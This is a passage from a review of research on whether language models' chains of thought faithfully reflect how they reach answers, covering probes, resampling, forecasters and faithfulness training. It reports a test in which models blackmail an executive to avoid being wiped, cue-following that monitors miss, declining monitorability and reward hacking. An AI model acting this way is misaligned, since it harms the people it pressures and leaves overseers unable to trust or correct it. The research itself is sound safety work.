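| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 0.26 |
| Maths with a numerical answer | 19.4% | 3.40 |

(A brief change is one that the model reverses within a few steps. Datta and colleagues filter these out for some of their results.)

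The model's choice of tool was nearly always settled before it wrote anything, but in maths its answer changed at least once in about 80% of traces. The paper's title therefore fits tool selection much better than maths. The average of 760 tokens appears to include only traces in which the answer changed, and there were only about a dozen of those for tool selection.

A trace can affect a model without changing its answer. On the multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable option, so a trace that raised the model's confidence in option C from 40% to 99% would count as having no effect.

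### Reading the answer from the model's activations

The other way to find when a model settles on its answer is to examine its activations, the numbers each layer produces for every token. This does not require the model to write anything extra. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers train the weights on traces whose final answers they know, then test whether the probe can predict the final answer partway through a new trace.

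Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that linear probes did little better than chance when they read a single token in the middle of a trace. They instead used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token when combining the tokens' activations. At successive points in traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, they compared three ways of finding the model's answer: using the probe, forcing the model to answer at that point, and having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the trace so far and report which answer, if any, the model had settled on.

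On a broad set of exam questions (MMLU), the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the reader could identify an answer from the text. On much harder science questions (GPQA-Diamond), all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement, where zero means the rates were equal. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the two sets of questions contrasted less, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

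In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned option B a probability of over 90% before the trace began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

The researchers also looked at steps where a trace backtracks, reconsiders or announces a sudden insight. These made up about 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the other traces. The researchers conclude that such steps are genuine when they appear. The difference supports a connection with real uncertainty, but if the model expressed doubt only when it was uncertain, the confident traces should have had far fewer of these steps. There was also no consistent pattern in whether the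 steps came just before or just after a shift in the probe's prediction.

### Predicting the answer before the first step

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained linear probes to predict a model's answer from its activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They tested five small models on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They calculated a direction, w, from the average difference in activations between questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", much as Zhao and colleagues calculated a direction for influential steps. The more closely a new question's activations point along w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes".

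They report the AUC, which is how often the probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case (0.5 is chance).

| Task | AUC before the trace | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Judging sentences about sport | 0.910 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

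(Averages over the five models.)

Cox and colleagues note that answers were generally harder to predict on tasks where the trace was more useful. But traces helped about as much with sport as with logic, even though the sport answers were much easier to predict. Gemma 2 9B fits the pattern even less well. Of the five models, it had the most predictable answers in logic, with an AUC of 0.878, yet it also gained the most from its traces, which raised its accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. A probe can therefore predict an answer fairly well even when the model needs the trace to get it right.

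To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt. This often changed the answer, and more often than adding a random direction of the same size. In one case, a model had correctly written that Lionel Messi is a footballer and labelled a sentence about him implausible. After steering towards "yes", it wrote that he is a basketball player and labelled the sentence plausible.

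Steering also produced traces with true premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them. Cox and colleagues take this as evidence that the direction affects the answer without going through the written reasoning. However, they were also steering while the model wrote its answer, so they may simply have pushed it towards one word. They acknowledge this and suggest testing it by stopping the steering before the final answer. Steering had little success on the one model they tested that was trained to reason at length.

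### Does an early decision make a trace unfaithful?

In the triangle example, the model commits to its answer at step 4 because of what it wrote in steps 1 to 4. The remaining steps add almost nothing, but the trace still shows how the model reached its answer. The same is true of the traces that Scalena and colleagues analysed, since they kept only traces that had helped the model answer. An early boundary in such a trace means that the model kept writing after it had reached its answer, not that it invented the reasoning afterwards.

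Reasoning is more likely to be a post-hoc explanation when the answer is available before the reasoning begins. Even then, the model might not use the answer that the probe finds. Cox and colleagues suggest that their probes detect general concepts, such as "implausible", from which an observer can infer the answer. They also found that replacing the models' reasoning on the anachronism questions with misleading reasoning changed more than half of each model's answers, even though the probes were almost perfect on these questions. The models could evidently answer them without reasoning, but the written reasoning could still change their answers.

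Later steps can also correct an answer that seemed settled. DeepSeek-R1 was tested on what a piece of code would print in Python 3. The probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, the reasoning took into account the difference between the versions, and both the trace and the probe switched to another answer. Anyone who had stopped the trace before then would have concluded that the model was committed to an answer it didn't end up giving.

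Such corrections may be uncommon, but stopping early can still lower accuracy. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect the boundary and stopped the reasoning there. On logic puzzles, this cut token use by only 6% and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. Some of the loss probably came from the probe stopping too soon, which is a reason not to treat its stopping point as the moment the answer was settled.

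A check that finds no mistake leaves the curve flat, just as a step that does nothing would. But the check might have changed the answer if there had been a mistake to find. An experimenter could test this by planting an error before the check and letting the model continue.

Scalena and colleagues point out that the words added to force an answer push the model to commit when it might otherwise have kept deliberating. The brief changes that Datta and colleagues recorded, more than three per maths trace, suggest that some forced answers reflect passing fluctuations. Forcing answers can also make a decision seem later than it was. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probes' accuracy rose during the reasoning while the accuracy of forced answers stayed the same, possibly because the models were not used to being interrupted. Sampling many full continuations from each point would show which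 answer the model was heading towards, but it would take much more compute.

The "New World Order" trace still misleads readers about how uncertain the model was, because it presents the question as open when the model already strongly preferred B. Its statements about the four options may all be true, and they may even describe why the model favours B.

### What difficulty changes

Boppana and colleagues' results on two sets of questions suggest that models settle on an answer early when a question is easy and reach one by reasoning when it is hard. How hard a question is depends on the model. Among versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, the probes could generally predict the larger models' answers to the same exam questions earlier, presumably because those models had learned more of the answers.

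Scalena and colleagues found instead that the boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task. The findings may differ because Scalena and colleagues dropped questions that the model could answer without reasoning, which removed the easy cases where Boppana and colleagues found the largest gaps.

Even on hard questions, models keep writing after they have found an answer. On three very hard benchmarks, Datta and colleagues found that the answer changed more often, but 32% to 67% of the tokens still came after the last change. So difficulty seems to affect whether the model has an answer at the start more than whether it stops once it has one.

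Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, report a result that seems to show the opposite. At each step, they checked whether the model's activations favoured the correct answer and whether the trace had stated it yet. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two agreed on 61.9% of steps, and agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy more. However, their measure also counts a disagreement when the trace has stated the answer but the activations do not favour it, for example because the model is about to write something else. The lower agreement therefore need not mean that models decide early on hard problems.

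### Solving more without writing it down

Newer models can solve harder problems without written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) links this to better pretraining and some changes in model architecture. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute warns that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take a strong student at most 6 minutes.

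As models improve, they need intermediate steps on fewer problems, so the argument that traces are more faithful on hard problems applies less often. A correct derivation becomes weaker evidence that the model needed to write it, and researchers have to rely more on other tests of whether the derivation accurately describes the model, such as counterfactual simulation.

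## Which steps change where the reasoning goes, and can a reader spot them?

Forcing the model to answer right after a step like "use Pythagoras' theorem" reveals little about that step, because it affects the answer through what the model writes next. Researchers can instead use resampling, letting the model continue reasoning from the same point many times to see where it ends up.

### How resampling works

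Researchers take a finished trace and have the model continue it many times from just before a step and many times from just after it. Each continuation, called a rollout, ends in an answer. The rollouts differ because the software picks each token partly at random. If 20 of 100 rollouts from before the step reach the right answer and 80 of 100 from after it do, the step raised the chance of a right answer by about 60 percentage points.

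This method leaves the trace unedited, so it avoids the unfamiliar text that makes planted errors and deletions hard to interpret. But it takes a lot of compute. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) generated 100 rollouts for each sentence in traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so each trace needed about 14,000 rollouts.

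The study used only 20 traces. The researchers ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 maths problems, chose ten hard ones that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong trace for each. A step can only change the answer much if the answer is uncertain, so this choice makes effects easier to find, but the findings may not hold for problems that are easy for the model.

### Three measures of importance

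Bogdan and colleagues used three measures of how much a sentence changes the model's answers:

- **Forced-answer importance.** Force an answer 100 times just before the sentence and 100 times just after it, and compare the answers.
- **Resampling importance.** Let the model finish its reasoning instead, and compare the answers from rollouts that start before the sentence with those from rollouts that start after it.
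- **Counterfactual importance.** Do the same, but drop any rollout from before the sentence in which the model simply writes a sentence with much the same meaning again.

Without this filter, a sentence that the model nearly always writes would seem unimportant, because most rollouts started just before it would contain it too. The researchers applied the filter using a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. They counted two sentences as different if the similarity between their lists was below 0.8. This was the median for all pairs of original and replacement sentences, so about half of the replacements counted as different.

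All three measures compare answers using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If p(a) is the share of rollouts that give answer a without the sentence and q(a) is the share with it, then

importance = Σ p(a) · ln[p(a) / q(a)].

Suppose that without the sentence, half the rollouts give 30 cm for the triangle's perimeter and half give 17 cm, while with it, 90% give 30 cm and 10% give 17 cm. The sentence's importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. It would also be 0.51 if 90% gave 17 cm and 10% gave 30 cm, because the measure doesn't depend on whether the sentence made the right answer more or less likely.

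### Why calculations lead on one measure and plans on another

Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance, but they had lower counterfactual importance than plans and expressions of doubt, including those where the model backtracks.

The triangle problem shows how this can happen. If the model has to answer right after writing "use Pythagoras' theorem", it may still have to guess, but after "the third side is 13" it can easily get to 30. Forcing answers therefore makes the calculation look like the important step. In full rollouts, a model that has chosen the theorem will nearly always go on to find the 13, so replacing the sentence that states the 13 changes little. But a rollout that starts before the model chooses the theorem may add 5 and 12 instead.

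The replacement sentences support this explanation. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled a plan or an expression of doubt, the model often wrote something with a different meaning, but when they resampled a calculation, it more often wrote much the same one again. The filter therefore leaves few rollouts for calculations, which makes their scores less reliable. The researchers warn that estimates from fewer than about ten rollouts are noisy.

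An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern on the same ten problems.

Resampling can also measure how one sentence affects a later one. In a trace about counting the digits 4 and 8 in a book's page numbers, the model got a difference of 89 and wrote that this seemed quite large. That sentence made the model 32 percentage points more likely to go through each step again.

### A number in base 16

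In the paper's main example, the model has to work out how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Five base-16 digits at four bits each make 20 bits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count.

| Sentences | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| 2–11 | Each digit is 4 bits, so the number has 5 × 4 = 20 bits. |
| 12 | It should check this by converting the number or looking for a leading zero. |
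| 13 | Alternatively, it could convert the number to decimal and see how many bits that needs. |
| 14–33 | 6 × 16⁴ + 6 × 16³ + 6 × 16² + 6 × 16 + 6 = 419,430. |
| 34–41 | This lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so it needs 19 bits. |
| 42–66 | This conflicts with the earlier 20. The model repeats the calculation, gets 19 again and suggests that leading zeros don't count. |

The share of rollouts that reached 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, which had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Forced answers don't show this turning point because at sentence 13 the model has proposed the conversion but has not calculated anything.

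Sentence 12 mentions the leading zero, which is the actual mistake, so a reader might well have chosen it. But noticing the possible problem did not lead the model to the right answer. In one rollout from just before sentence 13, the model started converting digit by digit, wrote the first 6 as 0110 and got the wrong answer. Going through decimal probably helped because it never produces that extra zero.

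### Do important sentences attract attention?

Resampling examines only the model's outputs. Bogdan and colleagues also studied its attention heads, which control how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. They found that some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, expressions of doubt and checks.

This agrees only partly with resampling, which found that checks had fairly low counterfactual importance. The attention a sentence received correlated only weakly (0.22) with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling, so attention is a poor substitute for resampling even though it takes much less compute to measure.

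Switching off the 512 heads most like receiver heads, out of the model's 1,920, lowered its accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7%. Switching off 512 other heads from the same layers lowered it to 37.3%. Receiver heads therefore seem somewhat more important than others, although switching off 128 of them made no clear difference.

Another test blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for each later sentence. The results also correlated weakly with those from resampling (0.20), though the correlation rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this agreement substantial, because resampling results are noisy and include indirect effects, while blocking attention is meant to isolate direct ones. Blocking attention also creates a condition that does not occur when the model is used normally.

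In the base-16 trace, blocking attention to sentence 12 strongly affected the later sentences where the model found and explained the conflict. So sentence 12 seems to have shaped the model's explanation of its answer, even though it did not make the right answer more likely.

### When a removed idea comes back

A model may also write the same idea a few sentences later. The filter for different meanings misses this because it checks only the first replacement sentence. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled again wherever the idea reappeared, until it no longer did. They call the number of attempts this takes the idea's resilience.

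They applied this to a test scenario in which a model learns from company emails that an executive will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. For each of four models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them had almost no effect on what the models did. Plans had the largest effect. The simpler counterfactual measure had shown little difference between types of sentence.

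Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences about survival are rationalizations. But the emails about the shutdown were still in the prompt, so a model could have acted on a survival motive without writing it down. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't rule this out.

The researchers also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences they wrote themselves or copied from other traces had little effect on the outcome. Sentences the model produced at that point, which the researchers selected for their meaning, had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. This suggests that tests that use handwritten edits can underestimate how much a model relies on its trace. The pattern may not hold in maths, where the model ignored 32.3% of its own sentences in the text that immediately followed, but only 9.2% of the handwritten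 ones.

A sentence can often appear alongside an answer without causing it. When Qwen3-8B screened job applicants, 99% of the traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a no, but resampling showed that writing this sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. By contrast, sentences noting that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by up to 7.5 percentage points.

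### Advantage

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, propose a measure that shows the direction of a step's effect. They borrow the idea of advantage from reinforcement learning. Let s be the prompt and the trace so far, and a the next step. Then

- V(s) is the probability that a rollout from s ends in the answer the original trace gave.
- Q(s, a) is the same probability for a rollout that starts after step a.
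- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of step a.

A positive advantage means the step made the trace's eventual answer more likely, whether or not that answer was right. The researchers also calculated a version based on the probability of the correct answer.

In one trace, a model is working on a competition geometry problem. At step 220, it writes that it may have made an error in setting up the problem, but this step has no effect on where the rollouts end. At step 305, it writes that the coordinates of point A may be wrong, and one of them does have the wrong sign. Before step 305, about 52% of rollouts reached the model's final answer, which was correct. After it, about 94% did, so the step's advantage is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

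Du and colleagues exaggerate slightly in calling the two steps indistinguishable from the text alone. Step 305 names a specific place to look, and a reader who checked point A could find the wrong sign. But few people would check every such suggestion in a trace of several hundred steps.

### Telling real jumps from chance

Some changes between consecutive steps are due to chance, because each estimate comes from only 50 rollouts. If the jump at step 305 was from 26 to 47 out of 50, the standard error of the difference is about 0.08, so a jump of 0.42 is far too large to be chance. A rise from 26 to 31 would be a jump of 0.10 with a standard error of about 0.10, so it could be chance. Reliably detecting a jump that small would take 392 rollouts from each of the two steps.

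Du and colleagues instead combine evidence from neighbouring steps:

1. Divide the trace into stretches where the probability of the final answer seems constant. Set the threshold for a new stretch high enough that at most 2% of simulated traces with no real change would get one.
2. Pool the rollouts within each stretch. A stretch of 25 steps has 1,250 of them.
3. Keep a boundary between stretches only if there is at least a 95% probability that the jump there is larger than 0.10.
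4. Discard it if the data can't pin the jump down to a single step.

The researchers call the remaining steps "consequential". Of 17,310 boundaries, 7,563 passed. To check the method, they selected steps using half of the rollouts and tested them on the other half. Between 97% and 99% of the selections held up, compared with 10% to 36% when they compared neighbouring steps separately.

The method handles gradual change less well. In simulations where the probability rose evenly over five steps, it wrongly attributed the rise to a single step 81% of the time. The researchers found signs of such gradual changes in 4% to 13% of real traces, most often in traces from a model with thinking mode on.

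### How rare are consequential steps?

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, mostly with thinking mode off. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, about 2% of steps were consequential with thinking off and 0.5% with it on. Thinking traces are much longer, so a trace of 300 steps would still contain one or two consequential steps.

Nearly all traces for the hardest competition problems had at least one consequential step, while traces for easier problems often had none. In correct traces with thinking off, checks and expressions of doubt were most often consequential. With thinking on, calculations and expressions of doubt were. But calculations and checks scored low in *Thought Anchors*, so the importance of a type of step may depend on the model and the measure.

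### A necessary step can have zero advantage

A step may be essential even if it has no measurable advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of evaluating a Boolean expression. To evaluate "(true or false) and true", a capable model first works out that the bracket is true, then that the whole expression is true. If every rollout from every point reaches that answer, every step has an advantage of zero. But the model may have needed the bracket's value, and might have answered wrongly if it had written "false" there.

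The reason is that V(s) already includes the likelihood that the model will take the step. The researchers show that

A′(s, a) = A(s, a) / (1 − π),

where π is the probability that the model writes step a, and A′ compares writing it with writing anything else. Suppose the model works out the bracket correctly 99% of the time and then always answers correctly, but answers correctly only 20% of the time if it writes something else. Then V is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.992, and the advantage is only 0.008. Dividing by 0.01 gives 0.8, which shows how much depends on the step.

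Counterfactual importance is meant to measure this kind of dependence. But in this example, 100 rollouts would contain only about one alternative step, too few for a reliable estimate. Methods that alter or remove text, such as the True-Thinking Score and AttriCoT, can test a step that the model would almost never leave out. So the finding that only 2% of steps are consequential doesn't mean that the other 98% are unnecessary.

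### What changes with size and thinking mode?

Du and colleagues also tracked the probability of a correct answer throughout each trace. It stayed clearly above 50% from the first step to the last in 25% of the smallest model's traces and 39% of the largest model's. Turning on thinking mode raised the share of such traces from 24% to 61%. Nearly all of this increase came from traces that would otherwise never have had a good chance of success.

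They conclude that size and thinking help because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. That doesn't follow, because a rollout from the first step includes all the reasoning the model goes on to do. A high probability at that point may only mean that the model reasons reliably. A model that can't answer without writing out Pythagoras' theorem, but always writes it out correctly, would have a probability of 100% from the start. Forced answers and probes are better tests of whether a model already has the answer.

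When models gave a wrong answer, they had rarely committed to it from the start. They had done so in 1% to 3% of wrong traces with thinking off and 12.4% with thinking on. With thinking on, models drifted gradually towards the wrong answer in 59% of cases and jumped to it in 24%. With thinking off, sudden jumps were slightly more common than drift.

### What a cue does to the trace

A cue planted in the prompt can leave little for the reasoning to change. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories from people asking whether they had behaved badly. In every case, online readers had largely agreed that the writer was in the wrong. A second version of each prompt added that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong. The model said the writer was not in the wrong in 37 cases without this cue and in 95 with it.

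At least one step was consequential in 58% of traces without the cue, but in only 15% with it. In one example, nearly every rollout from every point in the cued trace ended in the expert's answer. Near the end, the model mentioned the expert and adopted that answer, but the mention had no measurable effect because the outcome was already almost certain. A trace like this would still pass a cue test because it acknowledges the expert.

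Macar and colleagues found that a cue can also influence the reasoning gradually over the trace. They collected 40 traces in which R1-Distill-Qwen-14B followed a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it. They added the first sentence of each trace to a prompt without the suggestion, then the first two, and so on, and generated 100 rollouts each time. The share of rollouts that gave the professor's answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for the change. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the prompt included the suggestion, perhaps because it was less likely to recheck its reasoning.

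They call this nudged reasoning, a genuine but biased process in which no single step is a lie that a monitor could catch. The evidence for it is suggestive. The researchers selected traces that ended in the professor's answer, so the share had to rise at some point even if the suggestion didn't influence the wording. The gradual rise is more informative, but they didn't compare these traces with ones that reached the same wrong answer without a suggestion.

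The two findings are compatible because Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt during every rollout, so the cue could still determine the answer directly.

### Can a reader find the steps that mattered?

Du and colleagues used four Qwen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, as judges. Each judge received the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and estimated that step's advantage. They also trained critics, versions of the same four models with an added component that outputs a number. The critics learned from resampling results to predict the probability of the final answer after each step, and the researchers calculated advantages from these predictions.

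Accuracy would be a poor score, since a judge could be right about 98% of the time by calling every step unimportant. The researchers instead ranked the steps by predicted importance and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of steps so far that are consequential, and recall is the share of all consequential steps found so far. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.02 for a random one.

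Even perfect predictions would not score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. The researchers estimated the best achievable score, or noise ceiling, at about 0.6 by using half of the rollouts to predict the labels from the other half.

The best judge scored only 0.065 on problems from the main datasets. Training helped much more for wrong answers than for right ones:

| | Traces with wrong answers | Traces with right answers |
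|---|---|---|
| Critics' area under the curve | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Precision for the critics' top 0.5% of steps | 0.55–0.60 | 0.08–0.16 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.61–0.62 | 0.72 |

(The ranges for critics cover four model sizes.)

When the answer was wrong, the few steps that critics ranked highest were consequential about as often as the noise in the labels allows, but when the answer was right, most of their top-ranked steps were not consequential. Larger critics were hardly better than small ones.

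Critics may have done well on wrong answers partly because of an easy clue. Models with thinking off often produce a wrong answer suddenly at the end, so a critic can do well by choosing the step that states the answer. When critics instead had to find steps that changed the probability of the correct answer, the gap between right and wrong answers, measured relative to chance, disappeared. Critics could often tell where a model settled on its particular wrong answer, but were much worse at finding where it moved away from the correct one.

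Du and colleagues conclude that the text only partly shows which steps matter. A step's advantage depends on what else the model might have written, which a single trace doesn't show. But all the judges and critics were fairly small models, and none were people. A stronger reader might do better, especially one who knew from experience where the model tends to go wrong.

### Training a model to forecast behaviour

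Judges read a trace as ordinary English, but a model might learn to recognize patterns in it that mean something only for the model that wrote it. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained what they call Behavior Forecasters to do this. Each one starts as a copy of the model whose behaviour it will predict, and learns to output numbers from a single trace. The forecasters don't estimate the importance of steps. They make two other predictions:

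- **Rerun consistency** is how often the model would give the same answer again. If 9 of 10 runs gave this answer, the target is (9 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 0.89, the share of the other runs that agree.
- **Counterfactual sensitivity** is how much the answer depends on one part of the prompt. If removing a sentence lowers the answer's frequency from 90% to 30%, the target is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9 = 0.67.

The main experiments used the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B-Think on maths problems, logic puzzles and claims to check against Wikipedia evidence. Levy and colleagues compared the forecasters with two much larger models that had no special training and read the same traces.

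| Correlation with the model's actual behaviour | Forecaster | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun consistency | 0.571 | 0.308 | 0.305 |
| Counterfactual sensitivity | 0.731 | 0.690 | 0.672 |

The forecaster was much better at predicting whether an answer would recur. It was only slightly better at predicting the effect of removing part of the prompt, perhaps because a capable reader can often work out which facts an answer needs. For a smaller target model, Qwen3.5-2B, the forecasters were clearly better at both tasks.

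Levy and colleagues conclude that traces contain information about future behaviour that ordinary reading misses. They report that removing the reasoning substantially harmed predictions of both rerun consistency and counterfactual sensitivity, but their figures show a substantial drop only for rerun consistency, where the correlation fell from 0.568 to 0.316. For counterfactual sensitivity, it fell from 0.723 to 0.714, so a forecaster given just the prompt and the answer did almost as well as one also given the reasoning.

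The comparison is also uneven because the forecasters trained on thousands of examples of the model's behaviour, while the larger models saw none. Some of what the forecasters learned was specific to their training data. On a new kind of question, their correlation for rerun consistency ranged from 0.005 to 0.242. Further training on that kind of question raised the range to between 0.193 and 0.539.

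A trained forecaster needs only one pass over the trace, so it takes far less compute than rerunning the model or running a larger one. A developer could use it to flag answers that the model might not repeat, but it outputs only a number, so the developer would not learn from it why an answer was unstable.

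## Can training make chains of thought more faithful?

Rewarding a model only for right answers doesn't reliably make its traces more faithful. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way on 40 tasks, and on 19 of them its answers came to depend less on its traces. To improve the traces, a developer has to reward a property of the traces themselves, such as how well they help a reader predict the model's behavior or how much their steps affect the answer.

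### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the counterfactual simulation test into a training method, CST. They build the question pairs once, then repeat the other steps for up to six rounds:

1. **Build question pairs.** In the cue version, the original question contains a cue, such as a fake answer key, and the changed question leaves it out. In the general version, a language model writes a related question, for example by replacing "most" with "least".
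2. **Sample answers.** The model writes a trace and an answer for each question.
3. **Simulate.** A simulator reads the original question, trace and answer, and predicts the model's answer to the changed question. It also makes a prediction without the trace.
4. **Rewrite traces that fail.** If the trace led to a wrong prediction, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
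5. **Train.** The model learns to make good traces more likely and bad ones less likely.

The reward depends on both predictions:

| Prediction with the trace | Prediction without it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | −5 |

In the cue version, a trace can usually earn the reward of 5 only if the cue changed the model's answer, because the simulator rarely expects that change without the trace. This reward therefore also encourages the model to follow cues. Hase and Potts want the model to report a cue's influence whether or not it resists the cue. They chose 5 because that value kept the cue's influence roughly constant in large models.

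### Scoring how well a monitor detects cues

The simulator also serves as a monitor in the cue version. If it predicts a different answer once the cue is gone, it has in effect reported that the cue changed the answer. Most answers don't change, so a monitor that never reported any influence would still be right most of the time. Hase and Potts therefore use the G-mean, which balances two kinds of mistake:

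G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-positive rate)).

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly reports. Suppose a cue changes 20 of 100 answers:

| | Influenced answers caught | False alarms | Accuracy | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that never reports influence | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80% | 0% |
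| Monitor before training | 5 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 81% | 49% |
| Monitor after training | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 88% | 85% |

Training raises the G-mean by 36 points in this invented example, but accuracy by only 7.

### What improved

Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. Their questions covered exam subjects, law, ethics and whether one sentence follows from another. In the cue version, the G-mean rose by about 35 points on the exam questions and by 31 to 48 points on the other datasets. On the sentence pairs, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with a false-positive rate below 3%. Predictions made without the trace hardly changed, so the improvement came from the traces.

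The improvement from CST also carried over to cues and subjects that were not in the training data. After training on exam questions with cues, the smaller gpt-oss-20b improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets. Describing the test in the prompt, without training, raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean by 11 points, while CST raised it by 36.

On general questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and not always because of the traces. The advantage of seeing the trace over seeing only the answer grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on the sentence pairs, and from 1.5 to 3 points on one set of ethics questions. On the law questions and another ethics set, the simulator improved similarly with and without the trace, because the model's answers had become more consistent. Its accuracy did not improve on the exam questions.

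CST also had little success with cues that argue against an answer, such as a code comment that marks an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B learned to handle its training examples of these cues perfectly, but on new questions with the same cues its G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts connect this to older findings that language models handle negation badly.

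### Rewriting and verbalization finetuning

Rewriting gives the model a good example to learn from even when it would rarely write one itself. Hase and Potts compared rewriting with reinforcement learning alone, which sampled eight traces per question and rewarded the ones that worked. Rewriting reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten hours to reach the same score. On unseen cues, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average trace from 137 to 187 words, while the average with rewriting was 133.

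This advantage depends on the rewrites succeeding. Nearly all succeed on questions with cues, but at most 70% to 80% succeed on general questions, so for those Hase and Potts combined rewriting with 16 sampled traces per question.

An earlier method, verbalization finetuning, also trains on rewritten traces. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where Llama 3.1 8B followed a cue without acknowledging it. For each case, they took the trace Llama had written for the same question without the cue and had Claude 4 Sonnet edit it to give the cue as the reason for the answer. They then trained Llama on the edited traces.

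Next, they used reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward for following cues to wrong answers. On cues not used in the finetuning, the acknowledgment rate was 8% before finetuning, 43% after it and 94% after the reinforcement learning. At that final stage, 6% of all responses followed a cue without acknowledging it, compared with 88% for a model trained without the finetuning.

By that point, the model followed the cue in over 99% of cases. A model that always reported being influenced by the cue would have been right nearly every time, so the 94% doesn't show that the model could identify when a cue had influenced it. CST trains the model to make this distinction, since its traces are also rewritten to note when a cue made no difference. In Hase and Potts's comparison on exam questions, CST had higher recall and fewer false positives than verbalization finetuning, on both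 familiar and unseen cues.

### Why 35 points on cues and only 2 elsewhere?

Part of the gap arises because the 35 is a change in G-mean and the 2 is a change in accuracy. A large gain in G-mean can come with a much smaller gain in accuracy, as in the invented example.

The tasks also differ in how much the model has to explain. When the prompt contains a cue, the model has to report whether that one visible part changed its answer. A general question could change in many ways, and the model has to explain its answer without information about which of its reasons will matter.

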